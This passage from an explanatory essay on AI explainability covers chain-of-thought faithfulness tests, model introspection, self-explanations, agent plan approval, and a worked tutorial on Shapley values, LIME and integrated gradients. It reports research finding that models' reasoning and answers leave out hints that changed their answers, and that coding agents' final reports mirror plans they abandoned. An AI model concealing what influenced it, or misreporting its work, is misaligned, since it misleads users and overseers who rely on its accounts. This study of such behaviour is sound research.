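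Practice in admitting wrong answers to school questions carried over strikingly far. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, where the model could still read it, so the experiment tested candour and not whether a model can report a cause that nobody wrote down, such as the misleading names in the random-number function. The trained model also confessed whether or not it had achieved the objective. Its answers were reliable about what it had been told to do, but a user would still need the log to find out what it had done.

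### What written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards because it can affect the answer, which the model computes from both the question and the reasoning. But the model may instead reach its answer through calculations that don't appear in the text, in which case the written steps only justify the answer.

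Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biasing cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of the test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line added at the front saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option from the one it chose. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. They exclude questions on which the model did not switch. If a hint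 changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of those 40, the model scores 30%.

Young ran a test of this kind on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. When the hint was a user's opinion, the share across all models was only 53.9%.

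By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler reading is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what a missing mention proves, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A text that leaves out one influence may still describe the others correctly. That seems right, but such a text is little help to a nurse if it leaves out the influence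 that changed the answer.

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stayed the same after a cut, the removed text was probably not needed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially by task, so a good result on one kind of question does not carry over to another.

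Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues attribute this ability partly to better pretraining.

### Whether models can predict themselves

A model that understood its own behaviour should predict it better than an outsider with the same evidence. Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. Both then predicted what the first model would do in hypothetical situations. The first model's predictions were more accurate, and Binder and colleagues concluded that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider could not get from the data.

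The weak point is that the two models also differed in other ways. A model might predict itself well for the same reason it would predict a close copy well, without observing its own workings. Song and colleagues addressed this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) by comparing each model with others that had nearly identical knowledge. They asked models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but does not think such results show that models are aware of their own processing.

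Karvonen and colleagues have since repeated the comparison on behaviour that arose in ordinary conversations. Their software searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. They used the results to train models to read their own conversations and answer yes or no to whether a given edit would have changed their behaviour. The training worked, including on kinds of prompt the models had not trained on. But when the researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The trained models also did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation.

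### Whether their explanations help anyone else

An explanation can be useful without privileged access, if it helps other people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the counterfactual form of the simulatability test to 18 models. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its judgment. A predictor then sees a second patient who differs in one or two features and predicts the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

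gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. By topic, it was largest for questions about diabetes and smallest, at 6%, for moral dilemmas.

After about 6% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

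Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to privileged self-knowledge. The objection to Binder's result applies here too, because a model from another family differs in many respects. Karvonen's comparison is a cleaner test because both models learned from the same data, but it covered only two small models. For someone deciding whether to read an explanation, this dispute matters less than the fact that explanations improve predictions but leave most of the wrong ones uncorrected.

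The predictors were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive, though they came from a single domain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones because the explanations contained confident, specific and often false claims about what would have changed the behaviour.

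### Plans that users approve

An agent can also report what it is going to do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a separate planner first studies the project with read-only tools and writes a plan, which the agent shows to the user. If the user approves the plan, the agent starts work with its full set of tools. Otherwise, the user sends it back with comments. If something unexpected turns up later, such as a failed test that reveals a deeper fault, the agent can call the planner again for a new plan. Having the user approve the plan is close to the confirmation that Bellotti and Edwards wanted in cases of serious doubt.

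Some products let users change the plan. The everyday assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) shows its plan as numbered steps, and users can rewrite a step or add one. The assistant later turns each step into a specific action. A user who approves "pay the electricity bill" has therefore not yet seen the amount or the account, and has to check again when the assistant acts.

Developers find planning worthwhile. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draft plans with the agent because changing a design early is less work than repairing code later. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers use drafting to bring out assumptions and missing details, and some have several agents propose plans so that disagreements show where a plan is weak.

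However, interviews cannot show how many faulty plans people approve, and studies of people reviewing agents' logs are not encouraging. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface designed to help people find an agent's errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. They also cite a small study of four software engineers whose engagement fell as the task went on. People may do better with plans, which are easier to read than a log of every action, but a separate experiment would need to test this.

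Approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to the plan, either. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had strayed further, so straying was not a sign of bad work. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of the log. A user who approves a plan and later reads a matching report could easily conclude that the agent did what it proposed.

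Before starting, one developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may alter, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. The list of files is the most useful part for checking the work afterwards, because anyone can compare it with the log without relying on the agent's account.

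## How feature contributions are calculated

Feature attribution software runs a model on many altered versions of one input and uses the outputs to calculate how much each feature contributed, without relying on any explanation the model generates. With three features, a person can do the arithmetic by hand and see why two correct methods give different numbers for the same prediction.

### One patient and eight outputs

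Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of death at 38%, based on her age, low oxygen level and asthma. With all three features hidden, the model outputs 10%, the average for the hospital's patients. This average is the baseline, and the feature contributions must add up to the difference of 28 percentage points.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap, often with values from other patients. To get the output for age and oxygen alone, the software keeps this patient's age and oxygen level, copies the asthma entry from each of several hundred earlier patients in turn, and averages the outputs. Repeating this for every combination gives eight numbers.

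| Features shown | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 20% |
| Low oxygen | 30% |
| Asthma | 6% |
| Age and low oxygen | 50% |
| Age and asthma | 14% |
| Low oxygen and asthma | 22% |
| All three | 38% |

Including her age adds 10 percentage points when nothing else is known (from 10% to 20%), but 20 points when her oxygen level is already known (from 30% to 50%). Age therefore has no single effect in the table, and every attribution method is a rule for combining several effects into one number.

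### Shapley values

The best-known rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to paying employees according to how much the profit rises when each of them joins the people already at work. For a model, the features are the players:

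φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and M is the number of features. S runs through every combination of the other features, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the output with only the features in S shown. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. With three features, the weight in front of it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature, and 1/3 when it holds two.

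age = 1/3 × (20 − 10) + 1/6 × (50 − 30) + 1/6 × (14 − 6) + 1/3 × (38 − 22) = +13.3

low oxygen = 1/3 × (30 − 10) + 1/6 × (50 − 20) + 1/6 × (22 − 6) + 1/3 × (38 − 14) = +22.3

asthma = 1/3 × (6 − 10) + 1/6 × (14 − 20) + 1/6 × (22 − 30) + 1/3 × (38 − 50) = −7.7

The exact values, 40/3, 67/3 and −23/3, add up to 28.

The weight of each combination is the share of possible orders in which exactly those features come before the one being scored, if features are revealed one at a time in random order. Three features have six possible orders. Age adds 10, 10, 20, 8, 16 and 16 points in these orders, an average of 13.3.

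### The axioms behind the formula

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible table of outputs:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference, here 28 points.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if the hospital adds the outputs of two models, each feature's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two.

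Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the example can illustrate it. Any table of this kind can be split into pieces, each of which belongs to one group of features and appears only when the whole group is present. Alone, age adds 10 points, low oxygen adds 20 and asthma subtracts 4. Age and oxygen together add 40, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate values, so the piece for that pair is +10. In the same way, the piece for age and asthma is −2, for oxygen and asthma −4, and for all three together −2.

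The axioms determine how each piece is divided among the features. Features outside the group get none of it by the dummy axiom, and those inside share it equally by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a feature's contribution is the sum of its shares. Age therefore gets 10 + 10/2 − 2/2 − 2/3 = 13.3, as before.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this result into mainstream machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They replaced the classical axioms with three properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input contribute zero. Consistency requires that a feature's contribution not decrease if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of features. Among methods that express an output as a sum of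 contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

The theorem guarantees unique Shapley values only for a given set of eight outputs. A different way of hiding features would produce a different table of outputs, with its own unique Shapley values, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either table.

### Estimating the values when features are many

Three features need 8 outputs, and each extra feature doubles the number. Twenty features need about a million, and Sarpong and Commey treat exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that. Some models allow shortcuts. A decision tree reaches an output through a series of yes-or-no splits, and an algorithm called TreeSHAP can calculate the values exactly by working through the branches. Additivity lets TreeSHAP treat a model made of many trees one tree at a time.

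For other models, software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations. One way is to draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a simple sum to the sampled outputs:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if the software showed that feature and 0 if it hid it. The fit minimises the squared errors after multiplying each by

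(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features shown and C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full combinations, so the sum has to match 10% and 38% exactly. With three features, the other six combinations all weigh 1/3. With ten, a combination of one feature weighs seventy times as much as a combination of five, because a feature's effect is easiest to isolate when almost everything else is hidden or almost everything else is shown. Fitted to all the combinations, the φs are exactly the Shapley values.

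Sampling works much better when each combination of features is paired with its opposite, such as age alone with everything except age. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shapley values depend only on the differences within such pairs, so pairing cancels the part of the output that does not affect them. For example, if the outputs for age alone (20%) and for oxygen with asthma (22%) both rose by 5 points, no contribution would change.

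OddSHAP uses decision trees to choose which feature combinations to include, then fits only the part of the model's output that affects the feature contributions. In a comparison on eight models with 14 to 101 features, at about 100 model runs per feature, it had the best average rank. On the text and image models, however, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate. That estimator fits trees to the sampled outputs and then corrects for the trees' errors. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that estimates from trees alone may never converge to the true values, however many samples they use.

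### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to build a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case, even if it would be a poor match elsewhere. They accept that a person may be able to take in only a few weighted features.

The simple model doesn't have to use the same inputs as the complicated one. A text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME describes the text by which words are present. This on-or-off description is the interpretable representation. For the patient it has three switches, one per feature. The procedure is then:

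1. Describe the case as a row of switches, all on.
2. Make a perturbed sample by turning a random selection of switches off, and repeat this N times.
3. Convert each sample back into an input that the model accepts, and record the model's output.
4. Give each sample a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
5. Choose at most K features, using lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.
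6. Fit a weighted linear model to those K features and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z′ is a row of switches and z is the corresponding input. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the sample's distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any g with more than K features.

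For the patient, suppose the software uses all eight combinations once and weights them equally. The best linear fit is then

g = 9.5 + 13.5 (age) + 22.5 (low oxygen) − 7.5 (asthma)

The straight sum correctly gives 38% for the full case, but it gives 45.5% for age with oxygen, when the model's output was 50%, because it cannot reproduce the extra risk from those two features together. If the hospital's display had room for only two features, lasso would drop asthma. The clinician would then see two reasons for a high risk and no sign that a third feature had lowered it.

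Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways an explanation can fail. If the model is far from linear even near the case being explained, no linear explanation will be faithful, though the software can measure and report the misfit. The features being switched on and off may also leave out what matters. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches will reveal.

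### Three answers for the same patient

A simpler method starts from the full input and hides one feature at a time. Without age the output falls to 22%, without oxygen it falls to 14%, and without asthma it rises to 50%.

| Method | Age | Low oxygen | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +13.3 | +22.3 | −7.7 |
| Linear fit, all cases weighted equally | +13.5 | +22.5 | −7.5 |
| Removing one feature at a time | +16 | +24 | −12 |

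All of these rows are correct. The Shapley values divide the 28-point difference between this patient and the average one among the features. The linear fit gives the Banzhaf value, which is how much each feature changes the output on average if every other feature is equally likely to be shown or hidden. The Banzhaf values here add up to 28.5 points, slightly more than the difference. With only three features, they differ from the Shapley values only because Kernel SHAP forces the fit through 10% and 38%.

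Removing an entry shows what the output would be without it. A nurse who suspects that the asthma diagnosis belongs to another patient needs the removal contribution, −12, because the model would give 50% if nobody had recorded whether the patient had asthma. If the record said "no asthma", the output could differ from that 50%. The removal contributions add up to 28 here only by coincidence. If a model raised an alarm only when two signs were both present, removing either sign would cancel the whole alarm, so the two contributions would add up to twice the effect.

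### Integrated gradients

The methods so far treat the model as a black box. If developers can look inside a neural network, they can also compute its gradient, which is how steeply the output changes when one input changes slightly. But the gradient at the patient's own values can mislead. Suppose the risk score rises as oxygen falls, then levels off at its maximum. If a patient's oxygen is far below the level where the score stops rising, a slight change in oxygen doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though oxygen is the reason the score is high.

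Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients all the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points. The contributions should add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so developers can check whether they used enough points.

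The eight outputs don't show how the model behaves between the baseline and the patient, but we can assume that it blends smoothly from one output to the next as all three features move together. The slope for age is then 10 at the start, 13.5 halfway and 16 at the end. The halfway slope equals the coefficient in the linear fit, and the final slope equals the effect of removing age. The average slope along the whole path is 13.3, which is the Shapley value for age.

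Real networks may not combine inputs so simply, and the methods can then give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function whose output is the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, because that input determines the output throughout. Shapley values give each input half the credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their claim that the axioms uniquely identify integrated gradients also needed correction. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples, and provide four sets of axioms that do uniquely identify it within a class of methods.

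### Regions of an image

People learn very little from a single pixel, so LIME divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and turns patches off by painting them grey. For one picture, Ribeiro and colleagues took the three labels that Google's Inception network ranked highest and showed up to ten patches that supported each label. Each explanation took about ten minutes in 2016 because the software had to run the network on many altered pictures.

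Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs and gives every pixel its own number, usually with a black picture as the baseline. In a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the contributions were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions, positive around their edges and negative inside. But a pixel that is already black matches the baseline, so its contribution is always zero. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the contributions will not show it.

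### Text given to a language model

With a language model, the features are pieces of text, such as words in the prompt, sentences in a patient's notes or whole documents that a search has retrieved. The output is a passage of text instead of a percentage, so researchers usually measure the probability that the model would produce the same passage again.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct descendant of LIME. It deletes random selections of sentences from the model's input text and each time computes the probability p of the model's original answer. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear fit better because it has no upper or lower limit, and then uses lasso to give each sentence a score. It weights all samples equally, however close they are to the original, so its scores are closest to the equal-weight fit for the patient. An answer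 usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method needs few altered versions of the text. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

ContextCite looks for sentences that led to the answer, whether or not they support it. Suppose the notes contain "no history of asthma" and the model writes that the patient has asthma. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but ContextCite could identify the sentence that the model misread. Many citations in AI products instead show supporting text. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) describes systems that use separate software to match a finished answer to documents, and others in which developers train the model to cite as it writes. Developers can also ask for citations in the prompt, but these are self-reports and have the same weaknesses as other self-reports. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) warns that the model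 may not comply and may overlook a document in the middle of a long prompt.

Newer methods mostly try to avoid running the language model dozens of times for every answer:

- AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, partly by running a smaller model in place of the large one. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), the smaller the substitute, the less faithful its scores are to the large model.
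- AT2 uses attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. Averaging these weights works badly for some models. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn from deletion experiments which of the model's many sets of attention weights to count, and by how much. After that, scoring a new answer requires no deletions. They also use AT2 to trace an answer to sentences in the model's written reasoning.
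- *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a method for models that developers can reach only over the internet. A separate small model learns from past prompts and responses which sentences tend to go together, and then scores new ones without contacting the language model.

The last approach takes little compute, but its evidence is indirect because it doesn't involve deleting sentences from the new prompt to measure their effect. Researchers also still apply Shapley values to prompts. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Kernel SHAP to estimate the effects of 100 adjectives. An exact calculation would need 2¹⁰⁰ outputs.

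Attribution is harder for language models than for the patient's three features, because a model may have already learned the facts in a document it is given. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four current attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after training models on the facts in some of the passages. If the scores reflected only which passages support the answer, the ranking of the passages should have stayed much the same after training. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

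Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. Whether they are depends on what the scores are meant to measure, since a passage does have little influence if the model would have given the same answer without it. But a low score is ambiguous to a reader. A treatment guideline could score near zero because it is irrelevant or because the model learned it in training. In the second case, it is the page a doctor should open to check the answer.

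### Choices that change the result

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Much of this disagreement comes from settings that users rarely see.

A feature's contribution depends on the baseline it is measured against. In a 30-day readmission model with z = −3 + 0.02 × age + 0.5 × earlier admissions, an 80-year-old with two earlier admissions has an age term of 1.6 and an admissions term of 1.0. Those terms compare her with a newborn who has never been in hospital. Compared with a 60-year-old who has had one admission, her age contributes 0.4 and her admissions 0.5, so the order of importance reverses even though the model and the patient are the same.

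The baseline matters just as much for the risk of death. Suppose the comparison patients all have asthma but otherwise resemble the hospital's average. The starting point is now 6%, and the Shapley values are +12 for age, +20 for low oxygen and 0 for asthma. A doctor on a ward for asthma patients may well prefer these numbers, but they would be misleading on a general ward. The display there should name the comparison group next to the contributions, but it seldom does.

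When features are correlated, their contributions also depend on how the software fills in hidden features. Suppose a model uses only the oxygen level, and patients breathe fast exactly when their oxygen is low. Low oxygen raises the output from 10% to 30%. To compute marginal Shapley values, the software fills in hidden features from randomly chosen patients, as in the main example, so oxygen gets all 20 points and breathing rate gets none. To compute conditional Shapley values, it uses only patients who match on the features shown. Because fast breathing implies low oxygen, showing either feature gives 30%, and each gets 10 points.

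Conditional values can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model in which body mass index received high importance even though it was not an input, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Marginal values avoid this problem, but they require running the model on patients who could not exist, such as someone with dangerously low oxygen who breathes normally. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then proposed simplifying the computation by assuming that features are independent, which gives the marginal version. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding out which features a model's formula uses. Conditional values are better for finding out whether a model picks up a protected trait, such as race, through other features.

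Shapley values don't show interactions between features separately, whichever version the software uses. The patient's age and low oxygen together add 10 points beyond their separate effects, and the Shapley values assign 5 to each. Another patient could have the same three contributions without any interaction. Software can report separate effects and interactions individually, which is manageable for three features, but thirty features have 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations. In a blog post about a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman concludes that explanations of this kind have guarantees for simple models, which hardly need explaining, while for complex models SHAP averages over so many interactions that the results mean little. Her conclusion goes too far for a model with a few strong features, but it fairly describes a large network with thousands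 of inputs.

LIME's results also depend on how the neighbourhood is weighted. If each hidden feature halves a sample's weight, the fit for the patient changes from +13.5, +22.5 and −7.5 to +14.4, +23.1 and −8.9. If each hidden feature cuts the weight to a tenth, the fit becomes +15.6, +23.8 and −11.1, close to the effects of removing one feature at a time. A single setting, σ, therefore changes what LIME measures, and a user who sees only the bars cannot tell which setting was used. When there are too many combinations to run them all, random sampling also makes the numbers vary slightly between runs.

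### A contribution is not a cause

All of these numbers describe the model. Chen and colleagues point out that even marginal Shapley values, which researchers sometimes call interventional, describe interventions on the model's inputs, not on the things those inputs measure. If a nurse gives the patient an oxygen mask, the patient's oxygen reading may return to normal and the model's output may drop by about 20 points. Whether the patient is now less likely to die depends on her lungs, and the model's formula provides no evidence about that.

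Some versions of Shapley values try to take causes into account. They require a diagram of which features cause which others, and nobody has one for most applications. Even with one, the result would still explain the model's output, which could be wrong about the patient.

Misreading the asthma contribution of −7.7 could harm patients. Suppose the hospital has always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and more of them survived as a result. The model would then have learned a real pattern in the records, and −7.7 would accurately reflect it. But a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people, and that this patient could safely wait, would be withholding the treatment that helped earlier patients survive.

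## Whether feature contributions match what the model did

With three features, anyone can check a contribution against the eight outputs it was calculated from. Nobody can do this for a large network, even though a computer can log every multiplication behind a prediction. The log doesn't contain contributions, because a contribution summarises how the model responds to many altered inputs, and there is more than one reasonable way to summarise those responses. For example, nothing in the model determines how to divide the extra risk that age and low oxygen add in combination.

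Contributions can therefore be wrong in two ways. The software may estimate a Shapley value badly, which researchers can measure on models small enough for an exact calculation. Or the value may be exact but not mean what the user thinks. Experiments catch some of these errors, and some mathematical limits hold even when the calculation is exact.

### Substitutes for a right answer

One way to test an attribution method is to use it on a model that people can already read. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. They then treated the models as black boxes, had LIME pick up to ten words per review, and checked how many of the words the model had actually used were among LIME's picks. LIME found over 90% of those words for both kinds of model.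 A cruder method that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often leaves the output unchanged.

That was a good result for its time, but the test was lenient. It measured only recall, so it did not penalize a method for listing words the model had ignored. It also did not check the size or sign of any contribution. The models tested could also be understood without LIME.

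For more complicated models, researchers plant a feature in artificial data, train an accurate model on it, and check whether the attribution picks out the planted feature. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review such tests in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and point out that even a highly accurate model may not use the planted feature. If the model relies on a shortcut instead, an attribution that correctly identifies the shortcut will score poorly, while a method that ignores the model and highlights the planted feature will score well.

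Deletion tests avoid this problem by running the model again. The researcher removes features in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the prediction gets worse. However, the removed features have to be replaced with something, and a network may misclassify a photograph full of grey patches simply because its training data included nothing similar. Researchers can retrain the network on altered pictures, but then they are testing a different network. Redundant features can also make a correct ranking look wrong. If a patient has two symptoms and either is enough to trigger an alarm, deleting the top-ranked one changes nothing. Baer and colleagues report that the results of deletion tests depend on how researchers alter the features and which class the model predicts, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

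In another test, which needs no known right answer, the researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and runs the attribution again. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on saliency maps, which colour each part of a picture by its supposed importance. Random weights erase everything the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be describing that learning. It may only be tracing the outlines of objects, which would look convincing for any network. A map that does change proves little, though, because a method could get every contribution wrong and still give different results for different weights.

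Current benchmarks mostly refine the known-answer approach. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench, a set of artificial problems with known correct explanations. Correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, the Shapley-based methods did worse than MAPLE, which fits a local linear model and uses a forest of decision trees to choose similar cases. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. Hospital records have many features, most of them correlated, so the 90% result from 2016 is a poor guide to how well LIME would do on them.

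### Limits that hold for exact contributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that someone who uses feature contributions to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing, even when the contributions contain no estimation error. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. These two properties correspond to the efficiency and additivity axioms. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

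A feature's contribution may not show how the output would change if the feature changed. Suppose a model uses only body temperature. Its average output is 20%, and it outputs 30% for a patient at 38 °C, so temperature contributes +10 points. A nurse wants to know whether the output would rise or fall at 38.5 °C. In one model it rises to 35%. In another it falls to 25%, and slightly higher outputs at other temperatures keep the average at 20%. Temperature contributes +10 points at 38 °C in both models, so the nurse can't tell from the contribution which way the output would move. The contribution would be enough if the output had to follow a straight line, which is why the theorem requires a richer class of models.

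The nurse's question is easy to answer by running the model at 38.5 °C. Bilodeau and colleagues favour querying the model directly once the user has a definite question. Their theorem shows that contributions can fail but does not establish how often, and it does not make the +10 incorrect. It also does not cover LIME, whose contributions need not add up to the difference.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with every function the model might be, such as every possible decision tree, and keep those that give the observed output for this patient. From these, they keep only the functions that would also have produced the same explanation. If this second step leaves a less complex group of functions, the explanation is informative. They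 measure complexity as Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a group of functions can fit random labels.

By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general, as are gradients about differentiable functions in general. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow, and gradients do if the user knows that the function has small slopes and bends little. A developer could supply this information or guarantee that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of similar patients, which would also make it informative.

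Günther and colleagues call current local explanations meaningless without it, and doubt that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. "Meaningless" is too strong, because the nurse can learn from the temperature contribution that this patient's output is 10 points above average. But she can't use it to predict the output for the next patient, and I suspect few users would guess that from a bar chart.

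Correlated features cause trouble even for someone who wants only a ranking. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are collinear, meaning that they move together, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. They checked the result with 305 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

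Suppose that low oxygen and fast breathing always occur together. A hospital might train a model that relies on oxygen, retrain it a month later, and get an equally accurate one that relies on breathing rate. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model does. Caraker and colleagues address this instability by averaging SHAP values over many trained models. The average suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the illness. It is less suitable for a nurse who wants to understand a patient's score, because only one of those models produced it.

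### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score and a relevant one zero, and can therefore rank the irrelevant feature higher. The paper uses a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

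*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. The model has two features, each 0 or 1, and the case to explain is the top row.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
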